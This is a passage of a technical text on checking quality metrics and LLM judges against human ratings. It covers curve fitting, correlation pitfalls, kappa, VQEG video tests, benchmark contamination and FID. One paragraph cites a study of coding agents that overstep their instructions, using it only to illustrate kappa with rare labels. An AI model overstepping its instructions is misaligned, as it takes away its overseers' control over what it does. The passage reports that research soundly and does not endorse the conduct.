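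The curve has to be monotone, meaning that a higher metric score always leads to a higher predicted rating, or always to a lower one if the metric measures damage. Otherwise the curve could correct the metric's mistakes about which picture is better. A strictly rising curve also leaves the Spearman correlation unchanged.

Engineers fit the curve to the same human ratings that they then test the metric against, which makes the metric look a little better than it is. VQEG therefore asked for curves with few adjustable parameters, and BT.1676 divides the squared errors by $N-D$ instead of $N$, where $D$ is the number of parameters. With six pictures and a cubic curve, which has four parameters, the divisor falls from 6 to 2.

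The fit matters more in some comparisons than in others. *An Open source Implementation of ITU-T Recommendation P.808 with Validation* (2020) compared speech ratings from paid online workers with laboratory ratings of the same material. The RMSE was 0.237 points, and a straight-line adjustment reduced it only to 0.214, so most of the error did not come from the two groups using the scale differently.

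Fitting also removes any constant error, including one like PESQ's. This is reasonable when engineers want to compare metrics, since panels differ in how harshly they score. But people who read a metric's output directly as a MOS need to know the error before fitting.

### How the choice of material changes a correlation

Correlation depends on the items as well as on the metric. In each row below, the metric misses every clip by exactly 0.2 points.

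| Human ratings | Metric's scores | RMSE | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6, 3.8, 4.0, 4.2 | 3.8, 3.6, 4.2, 4.0 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1.2, 3.6, 3.8, 4.0, 4.2 | 1.4, 3.8, 3.6, 4.2, 4.0 | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| 1.5, 2.5, 3.5, 4.5 | 1.7, 2.3, 3.7, 4.3 | 0.20 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Adding one terrible clip to the four good ones raises the Pearson correlation from 0.60 to 0.99, although the metric is no better at ranking the good clips. Spreading the four clips over a wider range has the same effect. The terrible clip also raises the Spearman correlation, but by less.

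Engineers can check for these effects by removing the worst system and recalculating, or by reporting each quality range separately. VQEG's *Final report from the Video Quality Experts Group* gives separate correlations for low-quality and high-quality video. Someone choosing between two good compression programs needs the correlation for high-quality video, even if it is much lower.

### Averaging over systems

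Engineers can also correlate average scores for each system, which usually gives a higher figure because errors on single items partly cancel. Suppose the true quality of a group of speech synthesisers has a variance of 0.25, all recordings from one synthesiser are equally good, and the metric's error on a single recording has a variance of 1. Over single recordings, the metric's correlation with true quality is $\sqrt{0.25/1.25}$, or 0.45. Averaging 100 recordings per synthesiser reduces the error variance to 0.01 and raises the correlation to $\sqrt{0.25/0.26}$, or 0.98.

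A system-level correlation can be perfect even when the metric ranks each system's recordings in reverse order. Suppose listeners score three recordings from each of three synthesisers, giving the first synthesiser's recordings 2, 3 and 4, the second's 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, and the third's 3, 4 and 5. If the metric gives each synthesiser the same three scores in reverse order, every average is right and the system-level correlation is 1, but the correlation over the nine recordings is −0.6.

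The right statistic depends on how the metric will be used. Averages are enough for a company choosing a synthesiser, but not for a phone network that wants to flag individual bad calls. Speech researchers have traditionally reported averages. The crowdsourcing study, for example, computed its Pearson correlation of 0.954 with the laboratory over 50 kinds of transmission fault rather than over the 200 recordings. Averaging also doesn't remove an error that the metric makes on every recording from one system.

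### Resolving power

BT.1676 defines resolving power as the smallest difference between two metric scores that reliably corresponds to a difference people can perceive. A video service can use it to judge whether an overnight drop of half a decibel is worth investigating, which it can't judge from a correlation. *Accuracy and cross-calibration of video quality metrics* (Brill, Lubin and colleagues, 2004) explains the method and applies it to two metrics.

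Engineers first convert the human ratings to a scale from 0 (no visible damage) to 1 (the worst damage) and fit the metric's scores to it. Then they take every possible pair of clips, which for 100 clips means 4,950 pairs. For each pair they calculate

$$z=\frac{S_i-S_j}{\sqrt{V_i/N_i+V_j/N_j}}$$

where clip $i$ is the one the metric scores as worse, $S$ is a clip's mean rating, $V$ the variance of its individual ratings and $N$ the number of viewers. The normal distribution turns $z$ into a probability that clip $i$ really is worse. If 16 viewers give two clips mean ratings of 0.40 and 0.30, each with a variance of 0.04, then $z$ is 1.41 and the probability is 92%.

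Finally, engineers group the pairs by the difference between their metric scores, average the probabilities in each group and draw a curve through the averages. The resolving power is the score difference at which the curve reaches a chosen level, often 95%.

On part of VQEG's television data, neither PSNR nor a more elaborate metric, JNDmetrix, had a clear advantage in resolving power. Brill and colleagues found that JNDmetrix was slightly better at the 95% level, with 0.18 against 0.20 for PSNR. At the 90% level, PSNR was slightly better, with 0.14 against 0.15.

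A difference of 0.20 is a fifth of the scale, or 0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 5. The equivalent in decibels depends on where the pictures are on the fitted curve. For the six pictures above, 0.8 points corresponds to about 2.9 dB in the steep part between 30 and 35 dB. Above 40 dB, the ratings can rise by less than 0.8 points, however much PSNR increases.

Pinson writes that industry and technical experts rejected resolving power because thresholds this large suggested that even the best metrics had little practical value. Pinson also identifies three flaws in the method: it tests differences in human ratings more sensitively than differences in metric scores, it assumes that the human test is perfect, and its result depends heavily on the design of one dataset. Because of that last flaw, engineers shouldn't apply a published threshold to their own material, but they can calculate a new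 one from their own ratings. Even a rough threshold is better than treating every small change in the score as real.

### Sorting pairs by type of error

BT.1676's other tool sorts pairs of clips by whether the metric's scores and the panel's ratings lead to the same conclusion about which clip, if either, is better. The engineer chooses a threshold and treats two clips as tied on the metric if their scores differ by less than that. For the panel, two clips count as different only if their ratings differ by more than chance would explain.

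| Metric's scores | People rate the clips differently | People rate them about the same |
|---|---|---|
| Differ, in the same order as people's ratings | Correct decision | False differentiation |
| Differ, in the opposite order | False ranking | False differentiation |
| Within the threshold | False tie | Correct decision |

The ITU considers false ties the least harmful error and false rankings the worst, since they lead someone to choose the worse clip.

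Suppose an engineer uses PSNR to compare 100 pairs of clips, and the panel finds a difference in 60 of them.

| PSNR difference | Pairs | People agree with PSNR's order | People find no difference | People prefer the other clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.5 dB | 30 | 8 | 18 | 4 |
| 0.5 to 1 dB | 25 | 10 | 12 | 3 |
| 1 to 2 dB | 25 | 16 | 7 | 2 |
| Over 2 dB | 20 | 16 | 3 | 1 |

If every difference in PSNR counts, the engineer makes 50 correct decisions, 40 false differentiations and 10 false rankings. A threshold of 0.5 dB turns the 30 pairs in the top row into ties, 18 of them correct and 12 false. Raising the threshold further gives these results:

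| Threshold | Correct decisions | False ties | False differentiations | False rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0 | 40 | 10 |
| 0.5 dB | 60 | 12 | 22 | 6 |
| 1 dB | 62 | 25 | 10 | 3 |
| 2 dB | 53 | 43 | 3 | 1 |

Each increase in the threshold removes some false differentiations and false rankings but adds false ties. Of these thresholds, 1 dB gives the most correct decisions. If the engineer counts a false tie as 1 unit of harm, a false differentiation as 2 and a false ranking as 4, 2 dB is slightly better, with 53 units against 57 for 1 dB.

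Pinson reports that this method didn't catch on either, partly because nobody had said which threshold to use. Pinson proposes basing the threshold on how often human panels disagree. When two laboratories ran the same test, they ranked a pair in opposite orders only 0.15% of the time on average, and the rate never exceeded 1% in comparisons without a known problem. In up to 31% of pairs, one laboratory found a difference and the other didn't. Pinson allows a metric the 1% plus half of the 31%, so its false rankings and false differentiations can total up to 16.5%. In the PSNR example, they total 28% at a threshold of 0.5 dB and 13% at 1 dB, so the right threshold would be between those two values.

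If every score difference counts, however small, a metric can rank more pairs in the wrong order than a single viewer does. Pinson simulated informal tests by comparing single viewers with panels of 24, and a single viewer ranked about 12% of pairs in the wrong order. With no threshold, two of the metrics in a later VQEG test ranked 19% and 22% of pairs in the wrong order.

Ties in people's ratings also need some caution, because a small panel misses real differences. Even in carefully run tests with 24 viewers, two clips must differ by about half a point on a five-point scale for nearly all such pairs to show a significant difference. With nine viewers, they must differ by 1.0 to 1.4 points. With a larger panel, some apparent false differentiations would therefore become correct decisions or false rankings.

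### LLM judges that can return a tie

The same table works for an LLM judge that may answer "A", "B" or "tie". The judge has no numerical threshold to adjust, but changing its instructions can have a similar effect.

Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, studied judges' preference for answers that display citations by adding citations to one of two answers with the same content. On 200 pairs of general-knowledge answers, GPT-5.5 chose the version with citations 85.8% of the time. Each such choice is a false differentiation in BT.1676's terms. Stricter prompts telling judges to ignore citations moved these verdicts towards ties, as intended.

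The researchers then used 100 pairs in which both answers were correct but the one with citations left out a necessary reasoning step. Two human annotators preferred the complete answer in 91 pairs and called the other nine ties. The table below is derived from the tie rates that Zhao and colleagues report for their second-strictest prompt. The judges saw each pair in both orders, and a pair counts as a tie if the judge called it a tie in either order.

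| Judge | Correct decisions | False ties | False differentiations | False rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59 | 37 | 4 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 68 | 28 | 4 | 0 |

The judges often failed to choose the better answer, although they never chose the worse one. With the strictest prompt, GPT-5.5 chose the better answer in only 2% of comparisons. Accuracy stayed at 93% or higher when one of the two answers was plainly wrong, so a check that used only obvious mistakes would have missed the problem.

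A high tie rate isn't bad in itself, and it means little until you compare it with how often people call ties on the same pairs. On another 100 pairs, where the answers differed only slightly, at least one annotator called a tie 96% of the time, and the judges called ties about as often.

A judge does not have to give up one kind of accuracy for another. Zhao and colleagues tried a two-step method that rewrites each answer as a record of its reasoning, without the citations, and then compares the records. With this method, judges from the three commercial developers chose the better answer 97–100% of the time and never chose the worse one. The method costs more than five times as much, and because the rewriting step lists missing evidence, it may be doing part of the judging.

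### Cohen's kappa

Many studies of LLM judges report only the percentage of verdicts that match a human label. That percentage depends on which human label they use. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes a judge that agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items but with the majority on only 51%.

It also includes matches that would happen by luck. Cohen's kappa adjusts for these:

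$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the judge and the person chose labels independently, each at their usual rates. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose a person and a judge compare 100 pairs of answers. Both choose A in 50 pairs and both choose B in 20, so the observed agreement $p_o$ is 0.70. In 10 pairs the person chooses A and the judge chooses B, and in the other 20 the person chooses B and the judge chooses A. The person therefore chose A 60 times and the judge 70 times. By chance, both would choose A in 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of pairs and both would choose B in 0.4 × 0.3 = 12%, so the chance agreement $p_e$ is 0.54. Kappa is (0.70 − 0.54)/(1 − 0.54), or about 0.35, which is much less impressive than 70% agreement.

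When judges assign scores instead of choosing between answers, kappa also reveals constant errors that correlation does not show. A judge that scores every answer one point higher than people do correlates perfectly with them but never matches their scores. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 LLM judges, and 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores. Only 27 of those 36 also had a kappa comparable to the average of 0.801 between people.

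Kappa can be low when one label is rare, even if the raters agree on most items. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a study of coding agents that overstep their instructions, used Gemini-3-Flash as a judge. The judge's kappa with human annotators was 0.85 for one kind of violation but −0.01 and −0.02 for two rare kinds, despite high raw agreement. The study attributes the negative values to a known paradox of kappa. Suppose people flag 2 of 100 runs and the judge flags 2 different ones. They agree on 96% of the runs, but expected chance agreement is 96.08%, so kappa is −0.02.

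Kappa is rightly low in that example, because the judge missed both real violations. A common alternative for two labels, $2p_o-1$, would give this judge 0.92. Two violations are too few for any single statistic to show much about the judge. Researchers need to collect more violations and count how many the judge catches.

### A test of 21 LLM judges

Norman and colleagues ran the largest comparison of raw agreement and kappa for LLM judges. In March and April 2026, they collected about 541,000 judgments on three benchmarks, using 21 models from nine providers, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. MT-Bench supplied 2,391 comparisons labeled with people's preferences. JudgeBench supplied 350 items on subjects such as mathematics and coding, labeled with the correct answer. RewardBench supplied 2,981 pairs in which one answer is marked as better. The researchers turned off or limited most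 models' step-by-step reasoning, so the same judges might do better without those limits.

Norman and colleagues conclude that raw agreement greatly overstates judges' ability because it counts matches that occur by chance. On MT-Bench, every judge's kappa was between 33.8 and 41.3 percentage points below its raw agreement. The best judge by kappa, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had raw agreement of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511. The average gap was 38.6 points on MT-Bench, about 24 on JudgeBench and about 10 on RewardBench.

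Luck can't explain a gap that large. Rearranging the formula for kappa gives the chance agreement that Gemini's two figures imply:

$$p_e=\frac{p_o-\kappa}{1-\kappa}=\frac{0.849-0.511}{1-0.511}=0.69$$

Chance agreement would be 0.50 with two equally common labels and 0.33 with three, and the researchers use 0.33 for MT-Bench. With chance agreement of 0.33, raw agreement of 0.849 corresponds to a kappa of 0.77, which is less than 0.08 lower.

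Ties probably explain the rest of the gap between raw agreement and kappa. The researchers calculated raw agreement only on pairs where people had a preference. They don't say whether they also left ties out of kappa, but they list A, B and tie as the labels for MT-Bench and assume three labels when they explain the gap. If kappa includes ties and chance agreement is one third, a kappa of 0.511 means that Gemini matched people on about 67% of all pairs. Including ties then accounts for the 18-point drop from 85% to 67%, and correcting for chance accounts for the remaining 16 points. If judges rarely return ties, chance agreement might be nearer 0.38, and the two parts would be about 15 and 19 points. With either figure, if kappa includes ties, roughly half of the gap comes from comparing different sets of pairs.

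Other results support this explanation. Zheng and colleagues found almost the same change for GPT-4 on MT-Bench, from 66% agreement with ties to 85% without. RewardBench has only two labels. If they are equally common, kappa should be $2p_o-1$, which for Gemini is 0.912, close to the reported 0.898. *Rating Roulette* (2025) may have the same mismatch as Norman and colleagues' results. It reports 0.827 agreement between people on MT-Bench but a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.478, which together imply chance agreement of about 0.67.

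Reporting kappa is still good advice, and 85% does overstate how often these judges reproduce people's verdicts on MT-Bench. But correcting for chance while still dropping ties would fix only part of the problem. A kappa of 0.51 also doesn't show that a judge is weak, because Gemini matched people about as well as they matched each other. Zheng and colleagues found 63–67% agreement between people with ties included, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45 to 0.51.

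Agreement statistics also did not reveal the strong position bias of Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose repeatability was 0.992 and 0.988. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the answer in one position 62.5% of the time, but its kappa on MT-Bench was 0.437, almost identical to the 0.440 of Claude Sonnet 4, which had hardly any position bias. Researchers who show each pair in both orders should also count how often the verdict changes, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the measure of position bias. Minimax M2.7 had a position bias of only 0.020 but changed its verdict on 18% of MT-Bench pairs when the order changed.

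Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between a judge's verdicts and the difference in length between the answers. They describe this as low bias towards long answers, but caution that they tried only one prompt. Their measure also doesn't hold quality constant, so if better answers tend to be longer, even an unbiased judge should show some correlation.

The judges' rankings changed considerably between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B fell the furthest, from the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench to the 20th on JudgeBench, one of the lowest. The abstract gives this fall as 14 places, but the main text and a table give 15, which matches the published kappas. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only judge in the top three on all three benchmarks.

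Part of this movement is noise. On MT-Bench all 21 kappas fall between 0.376 and 0.511, and neighbouring judges differ by less than 0.01 on average. With 2,391 comparisons, the standard error of one kappa is about 0.014, so many of the ranks could easily change if the test were repeated, although comparisons between judges are somewhat more precise because they all judged the same pairs. The gap on JudgeBench between Llama's kappa of 0.283 and Claude Opus 4.6's 0.875 is too large to be noise. The two benchmarks also test different abilities, since a judge can predict which answer people will like without being able to tell whether a mathematical solution is right.

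## Testing on material the developers have not seen

Developers usually tune a metric on items that people have already rated, and some of its agreement with those ratings can be luck. Suppose an engineer takes 90 rated clips, computes ten quantities unrelated to quality, and finds the weighted sum of them that best fits the ratings. That sum will typically correlate with the ratings at about 0.33 (the square root of 10/89), but on 90 new clips the correlation will be close to zero. Fitting also inflates the agreement of useful measurements, and only a test on new material can show by how much.

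### VQEG's first television test

In 1998, VQEG published a plan that fixed the statistics and the timetable before any entrant had the test video. Entrants had to send a working program to an independent laboratory by 22 July and get it running there by 7 August. They would receive the video only after 25 September. They then ran their own programs, and the laboratories reran a secret random sample to check that the scores matched to within 0.1%, so a developer who had adjusted a program after seeing the video would have risked being caught.

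Independent laboratories chose 20 scenes, including a rugby match, a harp and scrolling text. VQEG's members chose 16 video systems by vote, ranging from heavily compressed video at 768 kilobits per second to studio equipment at 50 megabits per second. One was analogue tape that had been copied several times. The laboratories kept the exact encoding settings secret until the entrants had submitted their models.

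Half of the scenes were in the 50 Hz television format and half in the 60 Hz format. VQEG ran a low-quality and a high-quality test for each format, with 90 clips in each of the four tests. Eight laboratories collected 26,715 votes from 297 viewers.

Ten organisations entered a model, but VQEG reported results for nine. The tenth, from the Technical University of Braunschweig, measured only the faults typical of MPEG compression, and its developers ran it on eight of the 16 systems. VQEG left it out because every entrant had to score all the material.

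VQEG departed from its plan in two ways. It replaced one of the four statistics after deciding that the original would not serve its purpose. The new statistic grouped the models the same way the other correlations did, so this change probably made little difference. VQEG also added PSNR as a baseline in September 1999, more than a year after the entrants' deadline, and this changed how people read the results.

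### Nine models and a much simpler baseline

Depending on the statistic, seven or eight of the nine models were statistically equivalent to one another and to PSNR. VQEG recommended none of them as a standard. The table shows Spearman rank correlations with viewers' ratings.

| Test | PSNR | Best entrant |
|---|---|---|
| 50 Hz, low quality | 0.791 | 0.876 (KPN/Swisscom) |
| 50 Hz, high quality | 0.802 | 0.813 (NHK/Mitsubishi) |
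| 60 Hz, low quality | 0.710 | 0.865 (EPFL) |
| 60 Hz, high quality | 0.672 | 0.675 (EPFL) |

PSNR's correlation averaged 0.744 over the four tests. Only the model from the telephone companies KPN and Swisscom did better, at 0.746. Without PSNR in the comparison, correlations of 0.7 or 0.8 might have looked like good results for some elaborate models of human vision.

"Statistically equivalent" means only that VQEG found no reliable difference. Its test was not very sensitive, because it compared ten methods using four correlations for each. In the low-quality 60 Hz test, the best entrant led PSNR by about 2.8 standard errors. That would be convincing for a single planned comparison, but the ten methods form 45 pairs, and allowing for all of them raises the threshold to just over 3. Some models may have been better than PSNR on some material, but the test did not establish this.

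### Why PSNR did so well

VQEG's final report suggested that the variety of the material had hurt the specialised models' performance. In earlier, smaller studies, several of them had beaten PSNR on the kinds of damage they were tuned for. The developers' comments support this explanation. KPN and Swisscom had trained their model almost entirely on 50 Hz video, where its correlations were 0.876 and 0.810. On 60 Hz video, the correlations fell to 0.749 and 0.549. The Brazilian research centre CPqD reported that its model did badly on the copied tape, which was unlike anything in its training set. PSNR has nothing to tune, so it could not have this problem.

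The report's second explanation was alignment. Before anyone calculated a score, the equipment maker Tektronix had lined up every processed clip with its original and corrected its brightness and colour levels. Tektronix had also entered a model, but under the plan it did this work after the models had been submitted. PSNR falls sharply when a picture shifts slightly sideways, so alignment removes one of its worst weaknesses. In VQEG's second test, three organisations calculated PSNR for the same 60 Hz clips, each with its own alignment program, and the resulting correlations with viewers' ratings were 0.613, 0.699 and 0.785.

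The report also noted that all viewers had watched from the same distance on similar screens. Many of the entrants' models could adjust for different viewing conditions, which PSNR cannot do, but the test could not measure this ability.

VQEG's *Full Reference Television Phase I (FRTV-I)*, a later summary, concludes instead that the test's video systems covered too narrow a range of quality to tell the models apart. The final report had called the range "extremely large", but VQEG had split it between separate tests, so each covered only part of it. The table fits the later explanation fairly well, since the best entrants were clearly ahead of PSNR in the low-quality tests and almost level with it in the high-quality ones.

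A narrow range helps to explain why VQEG could not separate the models. It cannot by itself explain why PSNR was near the top, because it should lower PSNR's correlations too. The unfamiliar material and the alignment help to explain PSNR's high ranking.

### What changed in the second test

For its second test, which finished in 2003, VQEG concentrated on digital television as broadcasters deliver it to homes. The laboratories chose combinations of scenes and systems that would probably range from very poor to very good, and viewers rated them all in one test for each format. Models now had to do their own alignment. Six entrants finished, and 93 viewers rated 64 clips in each format. VQEG reported these Pearson correlations:

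| Model | 60 Hz (525 lines) | 50 Hz (625 lines) | Standardised in 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTIA (US telecommunications agency) | 0.938 | 0.886 | Yes |
| British Telecom | 0.937 | 0.779 | Yes |
| Yonsei University | 0.857 | 0.870 | Yes |
| CPqD | 0.835 | 0.898 | Yes |
| PSNR | 0.804 | 0.733 | Baseline |
| NASA | 0.759 | 0.884 | No |
| Chiba University | 0.681 | 0.703 | No |

According to VQEG's *Full Reference Television Phase II (FRTV-II)*, the ITU decided that four models were accurate enough to standardise. These were the four that beat PSNR on both 50 Hz and 60 Hz video. NASA's model had the third-highest correlation on 50 Hz video but did worse than PSNR on 60 Hz video. The resulting recommendation, ITU (2004), describes its models as superior to PSNR but warns that the test material contained no transmission errors, so the models had not been validated for broadcasts with a bad signal.

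The statistical evidence for the four models was less clear than the table suggests. VQEG first compared the correlations directly and concluded that it could distinguish two models only if their correlations differed by at least 0.35 on 60 Hz video, or 0.55 on 50 Hz video. By that rule, none of the six models could be told apart. But the calculation used the number of viewers instead of the number of clips, and it left out the conversion that the usual test applies to correlations. With both errors corrected, NTIA's lead over PSNR on 60 Hz video is about 3.4 standard errors, and CPqD's lead on 50 Hz video is about 2.9.

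VQEG did separate the models with another test, which compared their squared errors. PSNR's mean squared error was 2.95 times the best model's on 60 Hz video and 2.39 times on 50 Hz video, and any ratio above 1.81 counted as a real difference. This test was not in the plan, and choosing a statistic after seeing the data is usually a bad sign, because analysts can keep trying until one gives the answer they want. It is less worrying here because the models ranked in nearly the same order on all seven statistics that VQEG reported.

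Not all the material was new, either. In each format, nine of the 64 clips combined a scene and a video system from the first test, and entrants could have trained on those. CPqD and Chiba said they had used data from the first test. British Telecom, NTIA and Yonsei had each supplied one of the 60 Hz video systems, and their models took the top three places in that format. Supplying a system may have helped them a little, although each system accounted for only six clips. British Telecom also supplied a 50 Hz system, and its model came fifth of six in that format.

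### Rules that came out of these tests

VQEG released the video and ratings from its first test so that researchers could build better models. It also barred anyone from comparing a model trained on that data with the original entrants, because it had tested those entrants mostly on scenes and systems unknown to their developers.

The KPN/Swisscom model shows why the rule is needed. After the test, its developers kept the model's measurements but used the new ratings to recalculate the weight of each one. The model's correlation on 60 Hz video rose to about the level it had reached on 50 Hz video, which was useful evidence that the measurements were sound. But because the weights had been fitted to the test's ratings, the higher correlation did not show that the model would beat the other entrants on new video. Several other developers also said they had already fixed their models' faults,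 and the only fair way to check was another test with new material.

PSNR became a regular part of later tests. VQEG's *Multimedia Phase I*, which covered video for small screens and finished in 2008, used it as the minimum baseline for other models. VQEG's *Reduced Reference and No Reference Television (RRNR-TV)* did the same in 2009. In 2010 the ITU standardised the PSNR program, including how it corrects for a constant delay or picture shift. This prevents developers from making a new model look good by comparing it with PSNR scores computed on badly aligned video.

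No-reference models did poorly in all of these early rounds. VQEG published no results for any of them, including the Braunschweig model, in its first two television tests. In the 2008 round they were too inaccurate for the ITU to pursue a standard, and in 2009 developers withdrew them all. Progress since then has been slow, but ITU's *No-Reference Objective Video Quality Assessment Models for Full High Definition Video* came into force in July 2026, 23 years after VQEG's second test.

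### How PESQ passed its test

Before approving PESQ in 2001, the ITU validated it on listening tests that its developers had not seen. PESQ's average correlation with listeners' ratings was 0.935 on the 22 tests the developers knew in advance, and also 0.935 on eight tests that were unknown to them during development. If they had merely fitted PESQ to the tests they knew, the correlation should have been lower on the others.

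Those figures describe averages for each network condition, with a separate curve fitted to each listening test, so they do not show how well PESQ predicts the rating of a single call. An average over eight tests can also hide a poor result on one of them.

The standard listed several things PESQ was not meant to measure, including listening volume, the echo of a caller's own voice, and the effect of delay on conversation. PESQ lines up the two recordings in time before comparing them, so a two-second delay that would ruin a phone call may leave its score almost unchanged. The standard also listed conditions for which nobody had yet validated PESQ, such as music, several people talking at once, and some speech compression below 4 kilobits per second. The correlation of 0.935 therefore applied to one-way listening over the kinds of telephone connection in the tests.

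The ITU deleted *Perceptual evaluation of speech quality (PESQ)* (2001) as out of date on 5 January 2024, according to its page for the standard. Torcoli and colleagues instead date the withdrawal to 2018, when the ITU issued its last correction to PESQ.

### Whether LLM judges face unseen items

The benchmarks for LLM judges differ most from VQEG's tests in that developers can see the test items in advance. Anyone training a new language model can download MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench before they start, whereas VQEG's entrants had to hand over their programs before they received the video.

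Zheng and colleagues wrote MT-Bench's 80 questions and published them in 2023, along with people's votes. When Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges on MT-Bench in March and April 2026, the material had been public for nearly three years. Some of those models may have been trained on the questions, and some on the votes too. Training on the votes would be the more serious problem, as if VQEG had sent its entrants the viewers' ratings.

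JudgeBench, which Tan, Zhuang and colleagues introduced in 2024, takes difficult questions from existing tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Each item pairs a right answer with a wrong one from the same model, so the judge can't choose by favouring one model's style. But a judge that was trained on the original question may have memorised the solution. It would then pick the right answer without checking the reasoning, and it might do much worse on a new problem.

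RewardBench, published by Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues in 2024, also draws on earlier collections, including MT-Bench. It mainly tests reward models, which score answers during the training of other models. Later that year, the company Skywork found that its training data for reward models overlapped with RewardBench's prompts. It removed nearly 5,000 pairs and retrained its models, which then scored no lower than before. The overlap may therefore have done little harm, but nobody could have known that without retraining the models.

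*RewardBench 2*, by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), uses new prompts from people instead of reusing prompts from other benchmarks. Models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original. Most of that drop could come from a change in format, so it isn't proof that the models had memorised the old items. The new items mostly have four answers instead of two. A judge that picks the better answer in 90% of pairs has to get three comparisons right to find the best of four, and if its errors are independent it will succeed only 73% of the time (0.9³).

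Benchmarks for judges usually report what random guessing would score, which is 50% for choosing between two answers and 25% for choosing among four. Random guessing is a much easier baseline to beat than PSNR, which is simple but does measure something related to quality. A closer equivalent to PSNR is a rule such as "choose the longer answer". *AlpacaEval* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a project on automated judging, included this rule. It matched people's preferences 62% of the time, compared with 66% for individual people and 69% for the project's GPT-4 judge. The GPT-4 judge therefore beat random guessing by 19 points but the length rule by only seven. Every study that tests judges on people's preferences should report the score of a rule like this, since it is very easy to calculate.

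Judges get some independent testing. Norman and colleagues ran models from nine providers under the same conditions, and the Allen Institute for AI runs a public leaderboard for RewardBench, which it created. The leaderboard has also accepted unverified scores from developers, although it marks them as such. VQEG's laboratories, by contrast, reran a sample of every entrant's results.

Many researchers check a judge on items from their own new benchmark, as *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* did with 135 expert-labelled items. New items make memorisation much less likely. But the same team usually chooses the judge, writes its prompt and selects the items, so it can keep changing the prompt until agreement with the labels looks good. Setting aside some labelled items until the prompt is final would prevent this, though the team would need to collect a few more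 labels.

Keeping a test secret is harder with commercial language models than it was with VQEG's entrants. Researchers usually have to send each item to the company's servers, and then can't be sure it will stay out of future training data. It is therefore safest to use a hidden test once, on fixed versions of the models, and then publish it. The next round needs new items and new human ratings, as VQEG's second test did.

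## Checking whether scores hold for new kinds of system

A hidden test can only include systems that exist when the organisers run it. VQEG's 16 video systems came from the 1990s, when compression mostly damaged pictures with blur and visible blocks. A modern neural network can fill a damaged photograph with sharp, convincing leaves that were never in the original. A metric that handles the old faults well may handle these new ones badly, so engineers need to compare it with people's judgments again whenever a new kind of system appears. Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which researchers have used since 2017 to rank image generators, shows what can happen without this check.

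### How FID works

FID starts with Inception-v3, a neural network that learned to sort photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 categories. Just before it names a category, the network describes the picture with 2,048 numbers, called features. FID compares the features of a set of real pictures with those of a set of generated ones:

$$\text{FID}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2+\text{Tr}(\Sigma_r)+\text{Tr}(\Sigma_g)-2\,\text{Tr}\sqrt{\Sigma_r\Sigma_g}$$

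Here $\mu_r$ and $\mu_g$ are the average features of the real and generated sets, so the first term is the squared distance between them. The covariance matrices $\Sigma_r$ and $\Sigma_g$ show how much each feature varies and which features rise and fall together. $\text{Tr}$ is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. The three $\text{Tr}$ terms cancel out when the two covariance matrices are identical, and their total grows as the matrices become more different, so lower scores are better.

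With a single feature, each covariance matrix shrinks to one squared standard deviation, and the formula becomes

$$(\mu_r-\mu_g)^2+(\sigma_r-\sigma_g)^2$$

Suppose the feature is sharpness, and an engineer compares eight real pictures with eight from each of three generators.

| Pictures | Sharpness | Mean | Standard deviation | Distance from real set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 3, 3, 3, 3, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
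| Generator A | 4, 4, 4, 4, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Generator B | 4, 4, 4, 4, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Generator C | 1, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 9 | 5 | 2 | 0 |

Generator A's pictures are sharper than the real ones, and FID penalises this just as it would blur. Generator B gets the same score as A, though its average is right and its fault is too little variety. Generator C gets a perfect score even though none of its values occurs among the real pictures, because FID uses only means and covariances.

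### What the evidence from 2017 covered

Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues introduced FID in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) and showed that it rose steadily as they added more noise, blur or black rectangles to photographs of faces. This was a sensible first check, because a metric that failed it would be useless.

But PSNR would pass the same check, since more noise always lowers it, and it was still unreliable on the full range of distortions in TID2013. The right answers for the 2017 distortions were also obvious, since a face looks worse behind a black rectangle. Those distortions could not show whether FID would rank two generators in the same order as people would when the flaws in the generated faces might be odd teeth or mismatched earrings.

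Most of the generators researchers compared then were generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN consists of two networks trained against each other, one to make pictures and the other to tell them from real ones. Diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, became popular several years later.

### Six models in 2019

In *HYPE*, Zhou, Gordon and colleagues (2019) made one of the first careful comparisons between FID and human judgment. They showed paid online workers 50 real and 50 generated faces and asked which were real. Thirty workers judged each model. The score is the share of pictures they got wrong, so 50% means they did no better than guessing.

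| Model | Training photographs | Human error rate | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN (truncated) | CelebA | 50.7% | 131.7 |
| ProGAN | CelebA | 40.3% | 2.5 |
| StyleGAN (truncated) | FFHQ | 27.6% | 13.8 |
| StyleGAN | FFHQ | 19.0% | 4.4 |
| BEGAN | CelebA | 10.0% | 67.7 |
| WGAN-GP | CelebA | 3.8% | 43.6 |

If FID agreed perfectly with people, the rank correlation between people's error rates and FID would be −1, because better models should have higher error rates and lower FIDs. It was −0.029, with a p-value of 0.96. Zhou and colleagues concluded that FID was not highly correlated with human judgment.

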